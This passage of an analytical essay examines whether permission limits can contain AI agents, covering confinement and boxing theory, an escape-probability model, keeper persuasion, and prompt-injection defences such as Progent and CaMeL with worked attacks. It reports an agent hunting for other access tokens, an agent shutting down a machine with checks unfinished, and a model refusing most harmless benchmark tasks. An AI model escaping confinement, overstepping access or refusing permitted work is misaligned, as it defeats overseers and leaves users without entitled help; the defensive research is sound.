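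Repairs can also require an agent to weaken security. In Microsoft's demonstration of its Azure SRE Agent, restoring a system meant letting network traffic reach a database again. The agent offered three ways to do it. The fastest switched on public network access and let Azure services through the database's firewall. A slower one admitted only the web application's addresses, and the slowest set up a private connection. The presenter approved the fastest. The agent had recommended that option for quick restoration outside production, but the second option for production systems.

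The practitioners are right that some useful work needs powers an owner would not normally grant, since no sensible list of permissions for routine monitoring would include opening a database to public traffic. But an owner can grant such a permission for the length of an incident and then revoke it. With tighter permissions, the agent in this case could still have made the narrower repair it had proposed, but that would have taken longer during an outage.

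### Whether competition will force owners to grant more

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in May 2024) argues that owners may give agents more power even if they would prefer not to. As autonomous systems become faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and militaries might have to deploy them widely and cut back on costly human checks, or "risk being outcompeted". AI systems could then gain influence without scheming for it, because people would be handing it to them.

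When agents do the work faster, checking takes up a larger share of the total time, which puts pressure on companies to skip it. Suppose an analyst takes eight hours to write a report and a manager takes an hour to check it. Checking adds an eighth to the time. If an agent writes the report in a minute, checking raises the total from one minute to 61. A company that skips the check can respond far sooner, and its rivals may feel obliged to follow. Skipping the check also broadens the agent's authority, because it can then carry out actions it could previously only propose.

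Bengio and colleagues do not conclude that owners should give in. They want the law to hold developers and owners of the most advanced AI responsible for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. They also want governments to be ready to limit the autonomy of exceptionally capable systems in important social roles, and to require access controls.

Lee, replying in Understanding AI, points out that many organisations could already work much faster with less oversight but choose not to. Software engineers at banks and health care providers complain about the bureaucracy, but the people who sign off on decisions face financial, professional and legal consequences if they approve a bad one. In industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, the gain from extra speed is small compared with the harm a serious mistake can do. Lee expects agents to lead some organisations to accept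 a little more risk, but not to abandon human review.

Lee also replies that physical work is slow, which leaves time for review. That does not help with a failed online service, where a repair can take effect in seconds and every minute of review prolongs the outage. Lee concedes, too, that Claude Code was more useful on a "longer leash" than when it needed constant approval. The competitive pressure this creates depends partly on how much productivity companies gain when they stop approving each step.

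Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, accept that races to cut safety are common, and list American steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants and garment factories among the examples. These races happened because companies could pass the costs of poor safety on to others, and because customers and workers had trouble judging the danger. The races ended when regulation made companies bear those costs.

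Their modern example is the self-driving car industry in early 2025. Waymo had deployed cautiously and had the best safety results. Cruise had been more aggressive, lost its licence and was about to shut down. Uber had been forced to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for lax safety. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, and Narayanan and Kapoor left open how much these would harm the company. They believe that safety contributed to commercial success and that regulators' power to revoke licences kept companies in check. They conclude that arms races differ by industry and that each industry needs its own rules.

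Four companies are a small sample, and cars are a favourable case. A crash on a public road is visible, and investigators can usually tell whose car it was. A customer can't see that a company's agent holds an overly broad token, and may never learn that the agent leaked a file. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that hidden risks of this kind allow a race to start. They acknowledge that social media turned out differently from self-driving cars, and they have since admitted to overestimating how readily AI companies would take basic precautions.

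Narayanan and Kapoor, like Bengio and colleagues, want companies to pay for the harm they cause, but the two groups disagree about whether familiar, industry-specific rules will be enough. Neither Lee's reply nor Narayanan and Kapoor's does much to answer the worry about militaries, because a regulator that can take away a taxi company's licence has no such power over a rival country's army.

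## The case that restriction fails against very capable systems

The dispute over competition is about whether owners will keep an agent's permissions narrow. According to an older argument, narrow permissions would not be enough even if owners kept them, because a sufficiently capable system could get past any limits its owner set. Part of this argument comes from computer security in the 1970s, and philosophers later extended it to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms the best human minds at most kinds of thinking.

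### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can safely run someone else's program on private data. Engineers already knew how to stop such a program from opening files without permission, but it could still pass on the data the customer had given it. Lampson's confinement problem is how to prevent this, so that the program can send information only to whoever called it.

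Lampson sorted possible leaks by the channel that carries them. Storage channels are files and other stored data that the program can write and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its use. Covert channels are side effects that nobody designed to carry information, such as how busy the program keeps the computer.

A program that remembers nothing between runs and never calls another program would be confined. Lampson thought this rule "quite impractical", because even a seemingly harmless request to the operating system can leak information. A looser rule lets a confined program call other programs, provided they are also confined or the customer trusts them. The operating system has to be one of the trusted programs, so its designers must find and block every channel through which information could leak. Lampson argued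 that this was possible and that the number of channels was "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite". But he doubted that any rigorous method could identify them all in even a moderately complex system.

Blocking the channels can also reduce performance, because the operating system may have to slow the program down or generate pointless activity to hide what the program is doing. Lampson suggested that a customer who could accept some leakage might settle for capping its rate. Two years later Steven Lipner, another security researcher, judged that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to carry an unreasonable performance penalty.

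The channels exist whether or not the program is clever enough to find them. In 1973, a dishonest programmer would have had to build the leak into the program beforehand, but a capable AI agent might find a channel by itself while it works.

Confinement also does not stop a program from doing its job badly. Lampson knew of no general technical remedy other than certifying the program, but noted that the customer would at least have the incorrect output as evidence. People who ask an AI system questions they cannot answer themselves may not recognise an incorrect output, and may do harm by acting on it.

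### Limiting a system or shaping its aims

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined an "Oracle AI", which acts in the world only by answering questions. Few useful systems could have narrower permissions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. For example, it might manipulate its users, or they might come to depend on it.

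In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom treats oracles as part of a wider "control problem", the problem of getting an AI system to do what its developers want. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to part of the book, he compares this with the familiar problem of getting an employee to do what an employer wants. Lee takes comfort from the same comparison, but Bostrom treats the control of AI as a new problem that needs its own methods.

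Bostrom divides the methods into capability control, which limits what a system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. Capability control includes boxing, which minimises the system's contact with the outside world, and stunting, which limits its abilities or its information. It also includes incentives that make cooperation serve the system's own goals, and tripwires, which are hidden tests that lead to a shutdown if the system crosses a set limit. Capability control therefore covers limits on permissions, such as sandboxing, which is a form of boxing.

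Summarising the book in an article published by the technology-ethics institute IEET, the philosopher John Danaher stresses Bostrom's point that developers would have to put either kind of control in place before a system became superintelligent. Afterwards, the system might have a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that nobody could constrain it. Bostrom also warns against treating good behaviour as evidence that a system is safe, since a system with bad aims would have reason to behave well while it was still weak.

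An oracle, an AI that only answers questions, may not remain one. *Superintelligence 15*, the guide to a later chapter, reports Bostrom's view that anyone able to build a good oracle could probably build a generally capable AI. Language models have followed roughly this course, first answering questions and later acting through tools.

### The argument as premises

The argument against relying on restriction can be set out as five premises:

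1. A useful system must affect the world through some output.
2. People, or software working for them, act on that output.
3. The barriers around the system consist of software, hardware and people, all of which are fallible.
4. A system far better than its keepers at security and persuasion will find faults that they cannot.
5. The system will exploit the faults it finds.

If all five are true, nobody can rely on the barriers indefinitely. The damage from a failure depends on what lies beyond the barrier and whether anyone can undo it.

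People can act on a system's useful output, and its barriers can have faults, whether or not the system is very capable. A pocket calculator produces output that people act on, and software had faults long before anyone tried to confine an AI with it. Capability affects whether the system will find faults that its keepers have missed. That depends on specific skills, and on how they compare with what its keepers can do with their tools. A system could be brilliant at chemistry but mediocre at security, and the argument would then give little reason to doubt its sandbox.

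Finding faults does no harm unless the system exploits them, and whether it does depends on its aims. Even without hostile aims, a system that is trying hard to finish a task has a reason to get past anything in its way. In a small-scale example, Anthropic's coding agent met a login error and went looking for other access tokens. An attacker can also use prompt injection to give a system the aim of exploiting faults. A system without malice is therefore safe on this point only if it respects its limits even when they stop it from finishing the task.

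Restrictions also depend on people, because somebody can usually change the permissions or let the system out. "Human beings are not secure systems," Bostrom writes in a passage quoted in Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?* There is little direct evidence that an AI could persuade someone to release it. In informal games started by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, one person plays a confined AI and tries to persuade another person, who plays its keeper, to let it out. The person playing the AI has won surprisingly often, but there have been few games, and a volunteer has much less to lose than a real keeper would.

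A reader commenting on Lee's article at Understanding AI objected that human approval works only if an AI cannot persuade people to accept its plans, and gave the example of an AI that reliably produces very good ones. After approving hundreds of successful plans, a manager has good reason to expect the next one to succeed. The manager may then approve a harmful plan because checking has come to seem like a waste of time, even if the AI made no misleading argument for it.

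### The usefulness of a confined system

Severe enough restriction might still work, but a system confined tightly enough to be safe may not be worth building. Lampson accepted that some programs would stop working when confined. Bostrom similarly argues that a boxed AI has to interact with the world to be useful, and that it is hard to stunt a system's abilities enough to remove the danger while leaving it able to do valuable work. Withholding information may not help much either, because a very capable system could infer a lot from what little it has.

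Limiting how much information a system may send out makes it safer but less useful. Suppose chemists consult a confined AI about new drugs, and it can only answer yes or no. Ten answers can form only 1,024 different messages, so the system can do little to steer them, but the chemists have to think of every molecule themselves. If the system can send complete designs, it does much more of the work, but the chemists have to act on far more information that they may be unable to check.

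This trade-off is less severe when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. A mathematical proof written in a formal language is the clearest case, because a fairly small program can verify every step and nobody has to trust whoever found it. Engineers can sometimes do the same for software by proving that code meets a written specification. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor note that this method is already used on AI-generated code. But somebody still has to write the right specification, and nobody knows how to write one for a good business strategy or a safe drug.

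Bengio has proposed removing the system's goals instead of strengthening the barriers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with another group of colleagues, describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, another would use them to answer questions, and both would track their uncertainty. The system would have no goals of its own, so it would have no reason to exploit a fault or slant an answer. It could help researchers, and it could serve as a guardrail by estimating whether an agent's proposed action would cause harm.

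If this worked, the fifth premise would be false however capable the system became. But nobody has yet shown that developers can train a very capable system to have no goals. Even if they could, someone could build an agent from it by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and having a program carry out each answer. The combination would be an agent even if the model itself had no goals. Many companies would also still want agents, because a Scientist AI that only answers questions can't repair a failed server.

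### Imperfect limits and defenders with AI

An imperfect limit can still be useful, especially if someone notices failed attempts to get past it. Suppose each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success. If nobody is watching and the system makes 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

Now suppose that keepers sometimes notice a failed attempt, and shut the system down the first time they do. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and d is the chance that the keepers notice one that fails, the chance that the system gets out before they stop it is:

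p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p at 0.001 and d at 0.1, the result is about 1 per cent, even with unlimited attempts, a barrier no stronger than before, and keepers who still miss nine failed attempts out of ten.

The same formula shows why capability worries people. A more capable system might succeed more often and be harder to catch. If p rises to 0.01 and d falls to 0.01, the chance that the system gets out is about 50 per cent. The calculation also assumes that keepers shut the system down, though they may be reluctant to interrupt valuable work.

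Delay has some value too. *Superintelligence 13* compares capability control to slowing down AI research, because both help in the short term while people look for a better solution. It warns that a less careful developer's unconstrained AI might overtake the confined one, but suggests that this may be too pessimistic. A confined AI might be almost as useful as one that shared its owner's goals, or could at least help people reach a more stable situation.

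Defenders can also use AI to find and fix faults, and they have some advantages over the system they want to confine. They can read the sandbox's source code, attack it in private for as long as they like and repair it before they put anything inside. They can also simplify the sandbox so that there are fewer places where faults can occur. If a component is small enough, they may be able to prove that it is free of whole classes of error, although the proof relies on assumptions about the hardware and the rest of the system.

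A confined system needs only one serious fault to escape, so defenders have to close them all. The newest system may also be better at security than any tool its developers used to test the sandbox. They could ask the new system to do the testing, but would then have to trust it to report everything it found. Narayanan and Kapoor mention an alternative, in which simpler, more reliable AI systems oversee more capable ones. That could work for tasks that are much easier to check than to do, but it offers less protection if the overseer cannot understand what the more capable system is doing.

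AI helps defenders less with the human part of the barrier, because a software patch can fix a sandbox but can't get a manager to start reading the plans again. Owners can reduce their dependence on any one person by requiring several people to approve a change, or by not letting the people who consult the system change its permissions.

### Whether such systems will arrive

The argument matters little in practice if no system ever becomes far better at security or persuasion than the people overseeing it. Lee doubts both superintelligence and a "fast takeoff", in which a single agent rapidly improves its own intelligence until it is more powerful than the rest of humanity combined. Without a fast takeoff, supervision has a better chance of working, because no agent would be stronger than every institution that could punish it. The economist Robin Hanson, whom *Superintelligence 13* cites,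 argues that people trust their neighbours mainly because shared institutions keep the peace, and that the same could be true of AI systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the idea of superintelligence because they do not think intelligence is a single scale on which AI could rise far above people. They think AI should be compared with people who are using AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI will be the more intelligent. They grant that in chess, where speed matters, a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they think few real tasks are like chess. When a task does need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people already build narrow automatic tools and keep control of the whole system.

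They also made the testable predictions that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They believe people are already near the limit in these areas because the outcomes depend so much on chance.

The evidence so far refutes neither prediction, though it makes the one about forecasting look less secure. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, by mid-2026 language models had overtaken the median member of the public and were on course to match the best human forecasters around mid-2027. Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong only if models later clearly beat trained forecasters. On persuasion, Salvi and colleagues found in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) that the model usually out-argued human opponents in online debates when it had some personal information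 about them. But the opponents were not trained persuaders, and they risked nothing by changing their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised persuasion tests in which subjects risk at most a £20 bonus.

Mathematics gives more reason to doubt their general view of human limits. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, and AI systems have also found new proofs for problems that people had spent years on. Those people had computers, so slow calculation cannot have been the only obstacle. Even with good tools, people were probably not close to the limit of what was possible in mathematics.

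Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that mathematics is a favourable case for AI, because a computer can check a formal proof at once, so a model can practise millions of times without hurting anyone. They argue that progress is much slower where mistakes have serious consequences and learning requires experiments on people or organisations. That distinction is reasonable and probably applies to persuasion, but it gives little reason to trust sandboxes, because breaking into software is more like mathematics. A model can practise on copies of real programs, and a computer can tell immediately whether an attempt worked.

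The claim that AI will find faults its keepers cannot is therefore more plausible for software barriers than for human ones. It does not require superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, only a system far better than its keepers at security, even if it is ordinary at politics and business. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the keepers will have AI too. That helps if their AI is nearly as good as the system they are confining and they have reason to trust it. But if people eventually add as little to security work as they now add to chess, the keepers will be relying on one system's judgement to confine another.

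Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about persuasion also don't rule out a manager approving a harmful plan because all the earlier ones were good, since nobody has persuaded that manager to act against their own interests as they understand them. Narayanan and Kapoor describe only what they consider the median outcome, and do not claim that AI progress will stop there. Their doubts are a fair reason to spend effort on controlling existing agents, whose known break-ins, including the one at Hugging Face, exploited precautions that were weaker than they could have been. But those doubts do little to justify assuming that a sandbox that holds one model will hold its successors.

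## What enforced limits cost in usefulness

Even an effective limit doesn't help if it blocks so much legitimate work that the agent's owner switches it off. Researchers have tried two main ways to enforce strict limits without losing that work. One changes an agent's permissions during a task, and the other keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Most of the measurements come from tests of prompt injection, so they are better evidence about outside attackers than about agents that overstep by themselves.

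### Rules that change during the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that sits between an agent and its tools. Each of the checker's rules names a tool and the inputs the agent may give it. One rule might allow Slack messages only to a user called alice. The checker is ordinary software, and it blocks any tool call that no rule allows.

A language model writes the rules and revises them as the task goes on. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to do the tasks in Alice's email "TODOs for the week". At first the only clear step is to find that email, so the model allows one search. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent mail, posted to the user's Slack, so the model proposes three more tools and later narrows the Slack rule to the user's own account. One of the recent emails contains a stranger's instruction to forward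 the whole inbox to an outside address. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the checker blocks the attempt and the agent goes on to post the summary.

The obvious weakness is that the model revising the rules has read the stranger's email too, and might add a rule that lets the agent send mail. Shi and colleagues deal with this by treating tighter and looser rules differently. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that a policy P allows. Before a new policy P′ replaces P, an automated logic solver tests whether

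A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that P′ allows nothing P would have blocked. If the test succeeds, the new policy takes effect at once. If it fails, somebody has to approve the change. Between approvals the agent's permissions can only shrink, whatever an attacker gets the model to propose.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, Slack workspace, bank and travel service. It also has 35 goals that an attacker pursues by planting instructions in what the agent reads. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo, and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on a second benchmark, ASB. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as it had without Progent.

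To imitate a careless user, however, Shi and colleagues had the system approve every looser policy automatically, so the agent's permissions could grow. Attacks mostly failed because the model rarely proposed a harmful rule, so these figures do not measure the guarantee. Fewer attacks succeeded when the system refused every expansion, and none did when a security-conscious person reviewed every expansion. Even without revision, the first set of rules cut successful attacks to 2.5 per cent.

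Only 6 per cent of the policy changes on AgentDojo expanded the agent's permissions, so a reviewer would have had few decisions to make. But Shi and colleagues had allowed the agent to use non-sensitive, read-only tools on every task, which probably avoided many requests. They also ran most of the tests on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Against the newer Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8 per cent of the attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5 per cent with it.

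Progent controls only tool calls, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out, so an attacker can still get the agent to write a misleading summary. It also cannot stop an attack that uses only the permissions the task needs, such as a planted review that steers the agent to the attacker's hotel. Shi and colleagues excluded two such attacks from their AgentDojo tests.

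Other designs have kept agents useful, at least on short tests. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, hide each risky tool until the task needs it and a trusted source has confirmed that the agent may use it. An email agent would not see the tool for sending mail until someone had confirmed the recipient. On a benchmark they built, agents still completed the tasks that required such confirmation. The protection failed when an attacker could forge the confirmation.

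How much usefulness an agent loses depends a good deal on how a design enforces its limits. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that labels every agent, tool and database and blocks forbidden routes between them. An agent running under this system completed as many tasks as an unprotected one. An earlier design that isolated each tool behind its own model lowered task success by up to 34 per cent.

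### Forbidden combinations and a price for coming close

Progent's approver sees each request for more permissions separately, so it could miss a dangerous combination such as Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. When an agent has all three, a stranger can plant an instruction in the untrusted content that gets the agent to fetch the private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three stops this attack. For example, an agent that can't send information out may still follow the stranger's instruction, but it can't pass on what it finds.

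Meta's Agents Rule of Two turns this into a rule for designers. Within one session, they may let an agent do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive data, and either communicate with the outside or change something. The third is broader than Willison's because it also covers changes that send nothing out, such as deleting a file.

The rule can make an agent much less useful. An inbox contains both private data and text from strangers, so an assistant that reads it already has the two properties the rule allows and cannot send a reply by itself.

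Parkinson and colleagues build this rule into a scheme they call elastic least privilege. An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can temporarily lease more, up to a limit set by the owner. Each lease draws on a budget that slowly refills. The agent can see how much of the budget each lease would use, including how much is going to permissions it no longer uses, and can return permissions early. When a lease ends or the budget runs out, the software that issues credentials withdraws the extra permissions whether or not the agent cooperates.

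The price rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. Let φ be the share of that combination the session already holds. The price is then multiplied by

s = 1 / (1 − φ)

The Rule of Two forbids combining three properties in one session. A session with one of them has φ = 1/3, so s = 1.5. A session with two has φ = 2/3, so s = 3. With all three, the denominator of s would be zero, so s is undefined, and a separate check refuses the request regardless of the remaining budget.

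In Parkinson and colleagues' example, an agent that has read strangers' GitHub issues must fix a failing build in a public repository. Read access has a weight of 1 and write access a weight of 3. Reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access to a public repository counts as an outside channel, the session's second property, which raises the multiplier from 1.5 to 3, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. An agent that reads first, requests write access only once it has a diagnosis, and returns both when it finishes would use 93 units and hold write access for six minutes. Borrowing both at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes would use 240 units.

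A session keeps its properties after the access ends, because what the agent has read stays in its context. This rule closes a loophole but also blocks some legitimate work. For instance, an agent that had read strangers' text would need the owner to approve an exception before it could move private code into a public repository.

Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege but have not tried it with a real agent. Their example comes from a short simulation, with numbers chosen to illustrate the idea. They acknowledge that an agent might ignore the prices, or save its budget by leaving the task unfinished. An attacker could also stop legitimate work by making the agent waste its budget.

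### Two models, one of which never reads the mail

The second family of designs is based on where information came from. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) explains Willison's 2023 proposal that an agent should use two language models. A privileged model can use tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. If the quarantined model finds an email address, ordinary software stores it under a name such as VAR. The privileged model can then have a message sent to VAR without seeing the address.

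CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, extends this dual-model pattern. Its privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program before the agent reads anything. Software called an interpreter then runs the program and tracks where every value came from.

Suppose a user asks, "Find Bob's address in my messages and email him that the meeting is at three." Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a very similar plan of three steps, and CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

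1. The privileged model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a program that fetches the messages, extracts Bob's address and sends the email.
2. The interpreter fetches the messages and labels them as untrusted. The privileged model does not see them.
3. The quarantined model reads the messages and returns an email address.
4. The interpreter stores the address with a label that records its source and who may read it.
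5. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy check. This is a small piece of code that looks at the tool, its inputs and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

If one of the messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, nothing happens, because the program has no step that forwards an inbox and the only model that reads the instruction has no tools.

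But an attacker could write "Bob has a new address" and give their own. The quarantined model may return that address, and the program will then send the email to the attacker even though it follows the steps the user wanted. Only the policy check can stop this, for example by refusing any recipient whose address came from untrusted text. That rule would also refuse Bob's real address, because it came from the same untrusted messages. The user would have to confirm the address or send the email personally.

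### What CaMeL's checks cost

In the first results, CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks and performed comparably on the benchmark's ordinary tasks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). Later tests found a greater loss of usefulness.

In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With the policy checks off, it completed 66.7 per cent of the tasks with one model and 70.8 per cent with another. Turning the checks on roughly halved the completion rate, to 37.5 per cent with either model.

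The checks added little protection on this test, because keeping the two models apart had already stopped almost every attack. Among the attacked runs that finished, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded with the checks off and none of 588 with them on. The checks are still useful, since an attacker who knew how CaMeL works would target the values in the plan, as in the case of Bob's address. AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, so they are a weak test of how well the checks stop such an attacker.

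Separating the models makes agents less useful even without policy checks. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* using AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about industrial equipment in which one agent delegates work to four specialists. They removed 29 tasks that no agent could complete as written and used the remaining 112. With no policies set, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models.

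Most of the failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before it saw any data. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected can call another tool, but a CaMeL agent can only follow branches already in its plan. In several runs, a specialist that could not find data for the requested dates returned data for nearby ones, and the plan continued without anyone noticing the substitution.

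For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was smaller, at 13.4 points. Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest that more capable models cope better with the restriction, presumably because they foresee more of what a plan will need. This is limited evidence against the idea that a more capable agent needs looser limits to be useful, because only five models were tested and, on a second benchmark, the loss did not shrink steadily as capability increased.

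Their main finding concerns agents that pass work to each other. They gave one CaMeL agent access to a database of job applicants and another the tools for sending messages, and a third agent coordinated the two. Someone had planted an instruction in the database. The coordinator included a summary of the data in its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the whole request as coming from the user. The messaging agent then emailed the applicants' details to an outside address, even though each agent had followed CaMeL's rules.

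The remedy is to send instructions and data separately, so that the second agent's planner never reads the data. On AssetOpsBench, this lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. The same remedy should help with Lee's plan, which gives each task its own sandbox and has copies of an agent pass notes to each other.

Nikolaou and colleagues try to recover some of the lost work by checking the plan before any tool runs. If a plan could break a rule, their software shows the planner how, and the planner tries again. Suppose a company forbids disconnecting a computer without the security team's approval. The software would reject a plan that skips the approval, and the planner could add that step before the agent spent hours on analysis. This works when some plan both obeys the rules and does the job. The software may also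 reject some safe plans, because it checks ways a loop could run that never happen in practice.

### Deciding beforehand which data to trust

Garby and colleagues built LLMbda, a programming language for agents in which every value carries a label and every operation passes the labels on. They used it to write an agent called Randori, which differs from CaMeL in two ways that help it stay useful.

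First, the agent writes a program, tests it in a simulation of the real environment and fixes its mistakes there before running the finished program on the real bank account. CaMeL, by contrast, fixes errors in its program during the live run, when error messages may already depend on private or untrusted data.

Second, the program may "endorse" a particular piece of untrusted data, which means treating it as trusted from then on. The agent writes these endorsements before it reads any real data, so an attacker cannot cause it to add one. In the example of Bob's address, the planner could endorse the extracted address, but the address might be wrong.

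The table gives the share of banking tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it, as Garby and colleagues report.

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Randori, enforcement always on | 75.0% | 64.6% |

Across three models, Randori resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. It roughly matched the usefulness of unchecked CaMeL while enforcing its own rules throughout. The test had only 16 tasks, so the margins of error are around 20 percentage points either way, and a real difference between the two could have gone undetected. Randori also enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, which may account for part of its lead in usefulness over CaMeL with the checks on.

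Endorsement accounts for another part. When Garby and colleagues removed it, Randori's completion rate fell from 64.6 to 54.2 per cent with MiMo-v2.5, and from 75 to 62.5 per cent with a third model, Qwen3.7-plus. So strict enforcement did reduce the number of tasks completed, and the agent recovered some of that loss by loosening the rules at points its planner had chosen.

The security figure also includes many easier cases. AgentDojo's banking section combines 16 tasks with 9 attacks to make 144 pairs. In 97 of them, the attack needs a step that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so fixing the plan in advance is usually enough to defeat it. The other 47 pairs are a harder test. Attacks succeeded in 2 of the 423 runs on those pairs, and in none of the runs on the other 97.

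### What the noninterference theorem covers

CaMeL has no proof that its labels are always right, and Garby and colleagues found cases where they are wrong. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when an instruction that depends on a secret changes the variable. But a program can skip that instruction when a bank balance is high. The variable then keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value reveals that the balance is high, and the program can email it to anyone.

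LLMbda rules out this kind of leak with a noninterference theorem. Under the theorem, if only a program's secrets change, its public results stay the same, so someone who sees only those results learns nothing about the secrets. Likewise, if an attacker changes the untrusted inputs, the results labelled as trusted stay the same. The exception in both cases is whether the program finishes, which may depend on the secrets or the untrusted inputs. Because language models respond partly at random, "the same" means that the probabilities of the results don't change.

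Garby and colleagues also limit how much the exception can reveal. If the two runs fail to finish with probabilities d₁ and d₂, the statistical distance between their visible results, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, is at most

(d₁ + d₂) / 2

With failure rates of 2 and 6 per cent, for example, the distance is at most 0.04. If both programs always finish, it is zero.

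The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that a model writes while the agent is running. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified it. An owner therefore does not have to trust the model that writes the plan to keep secrets out of public results.

If a program unwisely endorses an attacker's text, the theorem still protects secrets, but the text can influence trusted actions. The developer also has to label every source correctly and put a check in front of every sensitive tool. Garby and colleagues modelled the bank and its tools inside their own language, so the proof does not extend to a real bank's software. It also does not cover bad judgement. An agent can leave its safety checks unfinished and shut down a virtual machine, as Microsoft's did, without revealing a secret or following a stranger's instructions.

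### When the untrusted text is the instruction

Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task. The user asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent did what the user asked and paid the attacker.

Labels cannot solve this, because a genuine bill and a forged one come from the same file. Software can forbid any payment whose details come from a file, and Randori blocked this attack when it could not endorse data, but such a rule also blocks payment of the genuine bill. Without that rule, a person or a model has to judge whether the bill looks genuine, and either can be wrong. Garby and colleagues note that the same case was one of two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation, and they regard it as a limit of the whole approach.

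A more open-ended request can undo the separation. One banking task asks the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. With its policy checks off, CaMeL sometimes wrote a program that could run any tool the file named. It fixed this plan before reading the file, as the design requires, but the plan still gave whoever wrote the file control over all the agent's tools.

The same difficulty arises in Progent's example, where nobody knows which tools the agent needs until it reads the email from Alice. Whoever approves the extra tools then has to decide whether the request reflects what Alice and the user want.

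In much ordinary work, an agent's assignment arrives as text from a stranger, such as a customer's complaint for a support agent or a bug report for a coding agent. Owners can still limit the damage if that text is deceptive, for example by capping payments or allowing them only to known recipients. A £100 cap limits the loss from a forged bill, even though it doesn't detect the forgery, and lets the agent pay small bills without help.

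### From short office tasks to long projects

Rules written at the start work so well on AgentDojo's tasks because, as Shi and colleagues observe, many of the requests state their goals clearly. An open-ended investigation, like the one in which Microsoft's agent traced a slowdown, is much harder to plan in advance because each step depends on the result of the last.

Suppose a plan written in advance has a 97 per cent chance of providing for what the agent needs at each step, independently of the other steps. It would then cover a whole five-step task about 86 per cent of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86), and a whole 50-step task about 22 per cent of the time. Real steps are not independent, and a good plan includes alternatives, but a small loss on short tasks could still become a large one on long projects.

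AgentDojo's attacks are also becoming less informative. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted the benchmark for groups of agents and found that GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacked runs with no added protection. They warn against treating it as immune, because participants in a large public competition found attacks that worked on every leading model they tried. When almost no AgentDojo attacks succeed against a defence, much of that result may therefore be due to the model. The usefulness scores can also be misleading. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the setting with attacks.

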